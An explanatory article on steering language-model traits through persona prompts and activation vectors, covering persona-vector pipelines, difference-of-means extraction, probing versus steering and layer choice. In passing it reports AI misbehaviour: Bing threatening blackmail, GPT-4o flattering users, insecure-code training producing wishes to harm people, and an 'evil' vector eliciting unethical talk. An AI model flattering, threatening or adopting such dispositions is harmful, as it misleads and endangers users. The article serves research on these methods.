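# Steering language model behaviour with implicit traits

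## What it means to steer a trait without asking for it

Steering a language model means changing how it behaves without retraining it. People usually do this with an instruction such as "be honest", which the model more or less follows. Implicit steering aims for the same change without the instruction. The experimenter either supplies text that suggests a trait without naming it, or alters the numbers the model computes while it writes. A trait, or disposition, such as honesty or generosity is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations.

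The dictator game, a standard experiment in economics, makes the difference easy to see. One player receives a sum of money, say 100 dollars, and decides how much to hand to a stranger, who has no say in the matter. A purely self-interested player would keep it all, so economists read the amount given as a measure of altruism. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, put the game to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. With nothing in the prompt about character, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average, against roughly 28% for people. Someone who wanted it to give more could do one of four things:

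1. Order it to be generous, or spell out the rule a generous player would follow.
2. Tell it that it is a generous person.
3. Give it a life story, or a set of past answers, that suggests generosity.
4. Change its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes each word, towards those it produces when it writes as a generous player.

Orders and labels are explicit steering because the trait or the wanted behaviour is written out in the prompt. Life stories and activation changes are implicit.

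Orders and labels differ in how much they reveal about the desired behaviour. *IDEEA* (2026), a paper on activation steering, uses both as comparisons in the dictator game. Its "weak" prompt asks the model to imagine being "an equality-minded person", while its "strong" prompt asks for the smallest possible gap between the two payoffs. The strong prompt states the scoring rule, so the paper treats its results as an artificial upper bound. A label alone can still have a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues changed a single persona word in the prompt, the model gave 49.1% of the money as a generous player and 22.1% as a selfish one. The selfish label probably had the larger effect because a model that already splits the money almost evenly has little room to become more generous before it gives away more than half.

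The distinction matters because a trait is supposed to carry over to new situations. If a model gives more because it was ordered to, that is weak evidence about what it will do in the next situation, which the order may not mention.

The line between explicit and implicit steering can blur because experimenters often use explicit instructions to build a steering vector, the list of numbers they add to a model's activations. Zhang and colleagues derived theirs by comparing the model's activations under the generous and selfish prompts, then added it under a neutral prompt that assigned no persona. Positive multiples of the vector moved the allocations towards an even split, and negative multiples moved them towards zero. This counts as implicit steering, even though the word "generous" was used to make the vector, because the classification depends on the text in the model's context when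 it answers.

Life stories can state some traits and imply others. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had models generate first-person narratives from the request "Tell me about yourself". In one, the narrator mentions being in their 60s and recalls a mother who would spend the narrator's whole allowance at the grocery store on long-stemmed roses at 29 cents each. The child wanted bread and milk but did not protest, so as not to take the roses away from her. The narrator states their age, but the reader has to infer their consideration for others. A story that included the sentence "I have always been generous" would still be labelling the trait, just within a longer text.

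### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Llama model above. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2-XL, one of the models steered in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), each activation holds 1,600 numbers. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, where moving the point in a given direction changes many of the numbers at once.

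Layers do not overwrite the activation. Each one adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the activation at layer $\ell$ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the list the token starts with, $a_k$ is what layer $k$ adds after drawing on other tokens (the attention step), and $m_k$ is what it adds after processing the token by itself. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Activation steering depends on later layers reading from this sum. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 15 is part of the input to layer 16, along with everything the model itself has added.

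A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation, often out of the user's sight. Post-training is the later training that turns a general text predictor, the base model, into an assistant that follows instructions. Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, describe a base model as a mixture of voices and a post-trained one as a single helpful voice. They found that perplexity (roughly, how poorly a model predicts a text) on Reddit posts was typically 50 to 100% higher for post-trained models than for their base versions.

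Steering an assistant means pushing against a default character, though perhaps not a very firm one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and compared the activations. These varied most along an axis with roles such as bard and ghost at one end and reviewer and consultant at the other. The models' ordinary assistant voice was close to the consultant end, and pushing activations away from that end made the models more likely to take on other identities. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

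### When a trait is value-laden

Some traits, such as humour or formality, are matters of manner. Others, such as generosity, cooperativeness and political leaning, are value-laden, which means that having more or less of them involves treating someone better or worse, or ranking one good above another, as an honest adviser ranks the truth above a client's comfort. The distinction is not sharp, because sycophancy can look like a style of politeness until the flattery replaces a true answer.

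Acting on a value-laden trait tends to mean giving something up, and this affects how to test for it. In the dictator game, a player who gives more keeps less, whereas agreeing with a questionnaire item about the joy of giving requires no sacrifice, even within the fiction of the test.

### Two ideas behind the methods

Activation steering assumes that a trait corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so responses that show the trait lie further along it than responses that lack it. This is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's appeal to a 2013 finding that subtracting the word vector for "queen" from the one for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". The survey lists studies that found directions for honesty, sycophancy,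 refusal and liberal or conservative perspective, among others.

A researcher may be able to read a trait from a model's activations by measuring how far they lie along a direction, but this does not guarantee that adding the direction will change behaviour, as steering requires. Lee and colleagues also insist that such a finding holds for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the trait, so researchers often cannot assume that it carries over to another study. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent everything as a direction, "almost certainly false", but grants that directions approximate some concepts well enough to be useful.

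Steering through context relies instead on the idea that a model infers from the preceding text which persona to write as. A persona is a character with its own beliefs, values and manner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim it is original. They hold that during pre-training a model learns to predict text by all kinds of people and characters, and so learns to simulate them, including real people, fictional characters, and both real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant. In their view, people using an AI assistant are mostly interacting with that character, and its traits largely explain what the assistant does.

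Marks and colleagues draw their best evidence from odd training results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and in conversations unrelated to code, the models then expressed a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would slip security holes into someone's program unasked. Training on such code is evidence that the Assistant is that sort of character. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the same code implies nothing sinister about its writer, so the explanation predicts that training on it won't make models broadly malicious. Models trained that way did not become broadly malicious.

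They also point to human-sounding behaviour. One Claude model explained sugar cravings by reference to "our ancestors". Another, while running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver in person, dressed in a navy blue blazer. Such anecdotes carry less weight than evidence from inside the model, since a model could pick up phrases like "our ancestors" without simulating anyone. Experimenters can make the Assistant sarcastic or sycophantic by injecting the activation patterns that appear when people in the training text behave that way. Lu and colleagues add that the main axes along which roles differ look nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, though they could check only this model and used text that the post-trained version had written.

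Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. At one extreme, the underlying model has aims of its own and merely plays the Assistant; at the other, it is a neutral simulator with no aims. One of their experiments fits neither view neatly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises a task the model prefers if a coin lands heads and one it disprefers if it lands tails. When the model continued the user's sentence, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model kept favouring the outcome it preferred, while the base model usually stayed near even odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues also warn that patterns inherited from pre-training may be easier for researchers to find, which would make the theory look better supported than it is, and that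 much heavier post-training might create goals that belong to no persona.

Implicit steering requires only that context moves the persona. Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested this directly by placing biographical facts about a single figure in a model's context as ordinary turns of conversation. The model began to answer as that figure, even on questions the facts didn't cover. Across nine personas and thirteen models, the share of answers given in character rose along an S-shaped curve as facts were added, passing one half within three to ten facts. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* reports that past behaviour also moves the persona, as models act on personas consistent with the conduct already in their context.

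A life story and a steering vector may be, in part, two ways of causing the same internal change. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports that prompts which bring out a trait move the activations along that trait's direction before the model starts its reply. The text does not have to name the trait. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes 385 trait directions and tests them on quoted lines from 256 characters, including Michael Corleone of *The Godfather*. The lines contained almost no trait words, but for 94.9% of the characters the resulting profile agreed to some degree with the expected one. The median correlation was a modest 0.33.

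### History and uses

Both routes took shape at about the same time. Researchers had been steering text generators through their activations since at least 2020, but the early methods needed a separate classifier or a fresh search for each vector. In August 2023 Turner and colleagues showed that they could steer a model without either, by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adding the result while the model wrote. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Two months later *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to honesty, power-seeking and other safety topics. For persona prompting, Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a prompt conditions a model on a particular kind of author, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots in 2023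 as role-players. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) treats both accounts as background to its own work on shopping agents. Survey researchers were meanwhile prompting models with lists of demographic facts, and by 2024 with whole life stories. In August 2025 the work on persona vectors introduced a pipeline that produces a vector for a trait from only its name and description.

The most pressing use is to correct traits nobody wanted. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared love for users and threatened blackmail. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 because it flattered users absurdly, a problem the company's tests had missed. Anthropic proposes monitoring trait vectors for early signs of such drift and steering against it. In its experiments, subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait after training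 worked but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better and hardly reduced general ability. Because the vector already supplied the trait, there was less pressure for training to build it into the model.

Other researchers use steering as a research tool. Zhang and colleagues wanted to find the internal features that cause a model to give money away, which they could not do by watching it play. Survey researchers want simulated respondents who answer as a particular person would, and the assistant's constant good nature makes that harder.

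Finally, developers want to set the character of agents, which are models that act on someone's behalf over many steps. An agent that negotiates or spends money will face situations its instructions don't cover, and its dispositions will have to guide what it does. Lambert ranks the available tools by effect and effort: prompting, which "gets shockingly far" but is unstable, then steering activations, then training the character in. The same tools can also instill bad dispositions. One of the vectors Anthropic tested was for "evil", and the model steered with it began to talk about unethical acts.

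## Finding a trait in a model's activations

Before experimenters can add a trait to a model's activations, they have to find the direction that corresponds to it. Most collect responses that show the trait and responses that show its opposite, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers call the result a difference of means. The arithmetic is simple, so most of the possible errors are in choosing which responses to compare.

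### The persona vectors pipeline

Anthropic's persona vectors pipeline automates the comparison, and several later studies reuse it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, and Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, describe its steps:

1. The experimenter describes the trait in a sentence or two. For altruism, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, describe responses that emphasise "benefiting other people, often at a cost or risk to the speaker".
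2. A capable language model turns the description into five pairs of opposed system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. Half of the questions serve to build the vector and half to test it.
3. The target model, which the experimenter wants to steer, answers the first 20 questions under both kinds of prompt.
4. A judge model (a second language model that does the marking) scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, meaning how fluent and well formed the text is. Wu and Henriksson discard any response that scores below 50 for coherence or for the character its prompt asked for.
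5. The experimenter records the target model's activations on each remaining response and averages them over the response's tokens. This gives one list of numbers per response at each layer.
6. At each layer, the experimenter averages these lists within each set and subtracts the "suppressed" average from the "encouraged" one.

In symbols, the vector for a trait at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

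where $D^+$ is the set of responses that show the trait, $D^-$ is the set that show its opposite, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of response $x$.

The filter in step 4 matters because a model doesn't always follow its prompt. If half of the "selfish" answers are kind, their average moves towards that of the kind answers and the difference shrinks. Averaging over only the response reduces the risk of simply recording the word "selfish" in the instruction, but doesn't eliminate that risk, because the response's tokens still draw on the prompt through attention.

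In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. Two cooperative responses have activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two selfish ones have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and subtracting the selfish mean from the cooperative one gives (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8).

An activation's projection is how far it lies along this direction. We calculate it by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. The cooperative mean has a projection of 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4, and the selfish mean has a projection of 1.4. A new response with activation (2, 3) would have a projection of 3.6, slightly closer to the selfish mean's projection than to the cooperative mean's.

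### Testing the vectors

Anthropic tested its vectors by adding them to two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reading their output. The sycophancy vector produced flattery and the hallucination vector produced made-up facts. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also checked its judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, against human ratings.

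Feng and colleagues ran the pipeline independently. They built ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five dimension. The Big Five are the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They added each vector while the model answered the 20 test questions, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait. The columns below give the steering strength, which is the number they multiplied the vector by.

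| Trait | −1 | 0 (unsteered) | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Judges from Anthropic and Google gave nearly the same scores, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single judge. The vectors clearly work for carelessness and sociability. Scores for compassion and dependability were already almost as high as they could go, and scores for self-interest barely changed. Feng and colleagues attribute this last result to safety training. Alternatively, the model may never have written convincingly selfish answers in the first place, which would leave the vector with little to capture.

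Zeng and colleagues ran into an extreme case of that problem. When the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples, so there was no first average to subtract from. They instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model and added it to the original. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that a model has no direction for the trait.

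They also applied the pipeline to 53 traits in two models. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was neither. Of the 52 traits other than evil in gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and five were neither. All nine traits they tested for agents, including "ethical" and "collaborative", were natural in both models.

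These labels are rough, partly because Zeng and colleagues averaged the gain over several layers, including ones where steering works poorly. Still, they suggest a difficulty for anyone who wants a more honest or cooperative model. A chat assistant may already sound so cooperative that a judge can't detect any improvement, even if the vector changes its choices.

A high trait score also doesn't show what else the vector contains. Wu and Henriksson steered models that were answering short school questions. Subtracting the hallucination vector should have made the answers more factual and, if anything, better. In Qwen3-4B, it made them worse, as did steering towards the opposite of each of the other six traits. Either the vectors contained something besides the traits, or steering itself disrupted the model.

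Anthropic says it is unclear why activations recorded while a model is already showing a trait can be used to cause that trait. It suspects that a persona persists over many tokens, so a model expressing one now will probably still be expressing it a few words later.

### What the contrast captures

A difference of means contains everything that differs, on average, between the two sets of responses. If the cooperative answers in the invented example were also longer, part of (3, 4) would reflect length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists other differences that can enter the vector this way, including syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task.

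What the vector captures therefore depends largely on where the contrast comes from. One option is to tell the model how to act in a particular task, such as taking as many risks as possible in a card game. This gives a strong contrast, but the vector may capture the wording of the instruction. Another option is to describe a kind of person, such as a thrill-seeker, without mentioning a task. This is closer to what people mean by a trait, but the model may respond with a caricature. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024) includes a "shy" answer to a question about entering a new market that begins "I-I think I can help with that" and continues with nervous laughter. A vector built from text like this may encode stammering as much as shyness.

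The experimenter can also leave out trait language, let the model make many decisions, and sort them by what it chose. Trait labels then can't influence the vector, but the model may have chosen differently because the situations differed. For example, a model that gave away more money in some rounds might have been responding to the stakes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine extraction methods and found that the choice of source largely determined whether a vector changed what a model reported about itself or what it did.

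The experimenter also has to decide what to subtract. Allbert and colleagues compared each trait with neutral prompts rather than with its opposite. The neutral prompts assign no persona, so the resulting vector probably includes whatever a model does when it takes on any persona. Where no matched opposite exists, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) recommends subtracting the average over the whole dataset. Using an opposite cancels more of what the two sets of prompts share, but it treats the trait and its opposite as two ends of one line, which Sun and Zhang suspect is wrong for altruism and selfishness.

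### Keeping wording cues out

The most direct protection is to make the two sets as similar as possible. For each Big Five trait, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences matched for length, topic and grammatical structure. For deception, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) goes further and uses the same reply in both sets. The system prompt describes the assistant as honest or as deceptive, and the reply is an unfinished true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The paper uses only the activations on this reply, which makes up 7 of the example's 56 tokens. Because the reply is identical in both sets, any difference in its activations must come from the context.

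Sycophantic replies agree with the user, so a careless contrast with non-sycophantic replies would produce a vector for agreement rather than sycophancy. To avoid this, Bajwa and Poesio included cases where the user was right, and 29% of their non-sycophantic examples are honest agreements. They did not test whether this was enough to separate sycophancy from agreement.

A steering vector can pick up answer labels even when no prompt includes them. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) looks at a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the model's mistakes fall mostly on one of the two answers, subtracting the activations for failures from those for successes largely yields a preference for the other answer. Steering with that vector can appear to improve reasoning when it only biases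 the model towards one label. The paper suggests balancing the two answers within both the successes and the failures, swapping the labels in some examples, or removing from the vector the directions that favour particular output words.

Adding more pairs solves only some of these problems. Turner and colleagues made their love-minus-hate vector from a single pair, so any incidental difference between those two words can affect it. The persona vectors pipeline can use up to 100 responses per side, and Sun and Zhang started from 500 combinations of prompt and question. Averaging over many examples cancels quirks of individual questions, but it doesn't remove a cue that runs through all of them. If the cooperative answer is always longer, for example, using a thousand pairs will only give a more precise measurement of the effect of length.

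Agreement between the pairs may be a better guide to whether steering will work than the number of pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works more reliably when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. In the invented example, (3, 5) minus (0, 1) and (5, 5) minus (2, 1) both give (3, 4), so the pairs agree perfectly. If one pair gave (3, 4) and the other gave (3, −4), the average would be (3, 0), which matches neither pair's direction.

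Prompt quality also matters, though perhaps less than one might expect. Feng and colleagues built vectors for the same Llama model using prompts from different sources, then scored the steered model on a personality benchmark. It scored 9.60 with prompts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8.93 with prompts by a Qwen model of about a billion parameters. With an ordinary personality prompt and no vector, the Llama model scored 8.39.

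### Why a good detector can steer badly

Instead of subtracting means, researchers can train a classifier, usually logistic regression, to separate responses with the trait from responses without it. The trait direction is perpendicular to the boundary the classifier learns. This method can be more accurate because a classifier can learn to ignore parts of the activation that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, while a difference of means does not account for this variation.

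That strength can be a weakness for steering. In the invented example, the first number ranges from 3 to 5 among the cooperative responses and from 0 to 2 among the selfish ones. The second number is constant within each group, 5 in one and 1 in the other. A classifier that separates the groups by the most reliable signal will give most weight to the second number, so its direction will be close to (0, 1).

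Suppose the experimenter steers from the selfish mean, (1, 1). Moving 5 units along (0.6, 0.8) leads to (4, 5), the cooperative mean. Moving 5 units along (0, 1) leads to (1, 6), where the second number is higher than in any cooperative response and the first is still at the selfish mean. If later layers use both numbers, they receive too large a change in the second and none in the first.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this by constructing a range of directions between the two extremes:

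$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much the numbers vary, separately and together, inside each group. A larger $\lambda$ makes the formula ignore more of that variation. When $\lambda$ is very large, the result approaches the direction of the difference of means, and as $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction becomes more like a classifier's. In the invented example, the variance is 2 for the first number and 0 for the second. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives (3/3, 4/1), or (1, 4), which weights the second number four times as heavily as the first. With $\lambda = 100$, it gives almost exactly the direction of (3, 4).

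Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering along this range in three models, for truthfulness and for positive sentiment. To make the comparison fair, they made every direction change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Detection was best with $\lambda$ at or near the average variance within the groups. There, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with only 60 to 89% for the plain difference of means. In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered most strongly was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected best. For truthfulness, steering with the direction that detected best had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means.

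The results for sentiment were less clear. The best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better than the difference of means. Much of that gain seems to have come from using different kinds of text for detection and steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for both, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

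Bajwa and Poesio found the same split in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and for awareness that a situation is high-stakes, logistic regression was best for detection and the difference of means was best for steering. For sycophancy, the result was reversed. They suggest the data may be partly responsible. The sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last word, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the signal. A version of logistic regression that learned which tokens to weight did not have this problem.

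Their measure of steering deserves some caution because it only records how the model answers a yes-or-no question about a transcript, such as whether the assistant in it was deceptive. In real conversations, the difference of means at double strength moved that answer by 1.34 times the normal gap between low- and high-stakes examples, compared with 0.32 for logistic regression. But when the steered model wrote its own replies to such conversations, a judge's score for the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. The difference of means is a sensible default on this evidence, but each vector still needs to be tested by steering with it, whichever method produced it.

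### Other ways to find a direction

**Graded scores.** Comparing two sets treats a trait as present or absent, though people are more or less agreeable. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. To "I feel little concern for others", it disagreed as Tony Soprano and strongly agreed as Logan Roy, the patriarch in *Succession*. They then recorded the model's activations as it answered ordinary questions in the manner of each character, and fitted

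$$s = w^\top a + b$$

where $s$ is the trait score, $a$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant and $w$ is the trait direction. The method uses differences of degree that a two-way split throws away. It also inherits the model's opinion of the characters, right or wrong. The directions cleanly separated adjectives that go with a trait from adjectives that go against it. As steering vectors they were less dependable. They shifted which statements about extraversion the model picked from a list, but they had little influence on open-ended writing. This may be the detector problem again, since regression also chooses whichever direction predicts best.

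**Principal components.** Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues applied it to the differences between paired activations. It can find a pattern that many pairs share, but the direction of greatest variation may not be the trait's direction. Frising and Balcells found that the highest-variance directions in their raw activations were almost at right angles to the trait directions, and that the highest-variance directions for different traits tended to coincide.

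Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average, which would leave nothing in the invented example because both paired differences are (3, 4). One of the two versions of the analysis in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, avoids this by measuring both members of a pair from their midpoint, which gives (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2). Principal component analysis also doesn't determine which way the vector should point, so *EasySteer* checks which set has the higher average projection and flips the vector if necessary.

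**Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes each dictionary entry as an approximately single-meaning feature and a potential steering vector. The experimenter still has to choose among thousands of them. One scoring rule, which *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses as a baseline, is

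$$s_i = \frac{|\text{mean}_A(i) - \text{mean}_B(i)|}{\text{var}_A(i) + \text{var}_B(i)}$$

which favours features whose average differs greatly between sets A and B and which vary little within each. Like a classifier, this rewards clean separation.

This method lets an experimenter see which features make up a vector and drop those that concern length or format. However, it requires the extra step of training an autoencoder, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) concludes that the approach is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

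Experimenters can also train a vector, adjusting it step by step until it produces the output they want, instead of comparing averages. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) froze the model's weights and used gradient descent to search for the vector that made a given sentence as probable as possible. Each sentence needed its own search.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) trains a transformation of a model's activations to control honesty. It uses prompts that differ only in words such as "honest" and "dishonest", and takes the activations before the model replies, when the two sets are about 95% the same. The paper argues for training because averages and principal components find directions that separate the two sets but don't necessarily control behaviour.

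Training a vector for its effect on the model, rather than looking for a direction that correlates with the trait, is a natural response to the detector problem. The risk is that training can produce any vector that meets its target, whether or not the vector captures the trait. For example, a vector trained to make certain honest-sounding sentences likely may produce those sentences and little else.

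### Searching for traits nobody specified

All of these methods except the sparse autoencoder's dictionary start with a trait that someone has thought of, so they can't reveal one that nobody has named. The autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels, so in principle the dictionary can reveal such a trait. A researcher can then work out what each feature does by steering with it.

Researchers can also train small add-on weights that push a model's answers away from its usual ones while keeping them fluent. They then subtract the original model's average activations from those of the altered model, steer with the difference, and observe how the behaviour changes. This can reveal behaviours as specific as asking follow-up questions, but some altered models behave in ways that no single vector reproduces.

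Allbert and colleagues extracted vectors for 179 known traits and sorted them into 20 clusters by how close the vectors lay. "Honest" was in the same cluster as "cooperative", "loyal" and "fair-minded", while "dishonest" was grouped with "ambitious", "confident" and "resilient". "Generous" and "altruistic" were in different clusters. The researchers chose the number of clusters, so the boundaries between them shouldn't carry much weight. Even so, if the vector for dishonesty lies close to the one for confidence, steering a model towards dishonesty may well make it somewhat more confident too.

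There may be fewer separate traits than there are names for them. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) used 1,520 contrasting pairs of prompts to look for five agent traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. Its subtitle summarises the result as "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits". Lu and colleagues ran the persona vectors pipeline on 240 traits and used principal components to look for the main dimensions among them. Anthropic still considers it an open question whether there is a natural set of basic traits that make up all personas.

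How traits relate to each other in a model's activations also need not match how they relate in its behaviour. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned towards a different trait, with their base model. About half the length of each version's shift in activations lay along a direction common to all of them, which seems to reflect fine-tuning in general. Once this common part was removed, the shifts for traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, pointed no further apart than those for randomly chosen pairs.

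## Adding a trait direction while the model writes

Once experimenters have a steering vector, they have to decide which layer to add it to, which tokens to change, how hard to push, and whether to push every time or only when the model strays. The simplest recipe, fixed addition, treats every token alike. If $h$ is a token's activation at the chosen layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, the new activation is

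$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In the invented example, the vector is (3, 4), the difference between the cooperative and selfish means. A token at (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, close to the selfish mean's 1.4. Adding the vector at strength 1 moves the token to (5, 5), where its projection is 7.0, slightly past the cooperative mean's 6.4.

### Which layer

Steering usually works best in the middle layers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested every layer of two models. They gave each model a system prompt that made it dismissive towards distressed users, then tried to restore its compassion by steering. Fixed addition worked best 36% of the way up Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (layer 29 of 80) and 50% of the way up Qwen3.6-27B (layer 32 of 64), so even the best relative depth in one model is a poor guide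 to where to steer another.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) may help explain why early layers do worse. In its experiments on eleven models, steering an early layer also changed word probabilities, but the words that became most likely had less to do with the trait.

The best layer can also vary between prompts, so *Where to Steer* (2026) trains a predictor to choose the layer from the input. *TopoSteer* (2026) ranks layers by the geometry of the activations already collected to build the vector, so it needs no trial runs.

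In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered five open models along the Big Five personality traits, using two layers at once: one fixed for each trait and one chosen for each prompt. To find the fixed layer, they added a small amount of the trait's vector at each layer separately while the model read neutral prompts, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Their score combined the size of the change in the probabilities, the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another), and how often the most likely token changed. For each new prompt, they ran a simpler version of this test and picked the layer where the vector changed the output most. They gave the fixed layer a weight of 0.8 and the other layer 0.2.

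A judge model rated the answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the hybrid method's scores for steering up and steering down differed by 2.64 points on average across the five traits. The gap was 1.47 points with the fixed layer alone and 0.98 with the prompt-specific layer alone. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the hybrid's larger gap to its mixture of stability and sensitivity to the prompt. But only the hybrid steers at two layers, and they did not test two fixed layers, so it's hard to tell how much the prompt-specific choice contributes. They report that giving the prompt-specific layer a weight above about 0.3 made steering much weaker.

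They set the strength as high as they could while keeping average fluency at 3.5 out of 5 or better, though several of the reported averages fall slightly below that. The fluency instructions printed in the paper are for rating the personality trait instead. This may be a copying error, because the fluency and trait scores differ. For example, the Llama model steered towards low neuroticism scored 1.0 for the trait and 5.0 for fluency.

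The models mostly kept their general ability. The Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, changed by between −2.2 and +0.5 percentage points depending on the trait. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder reasoning questions, the change ranged from −6 to +2 points. Ministral-8B, which was steered more strongly, lost up to 5.4 points on MMLU and 9 on ARC-Challenge.

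### Which tokens

Experimenters can steer every token, including those in the prompt, or only the tokens the model writes. In the compassion test, the Llama model scored 25 out of 100 under the hostile prompt and 81 under a well-meaning one. Fixed addition on every token raised the score under the hostile prompt to 78, while steering only the response raised it to 62. The gap was wider for honesty. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt's activations weakens the hostile instruction before the model starts to answer. Coherence was slightly lower with every token steered (87) than with only the response steered (93).

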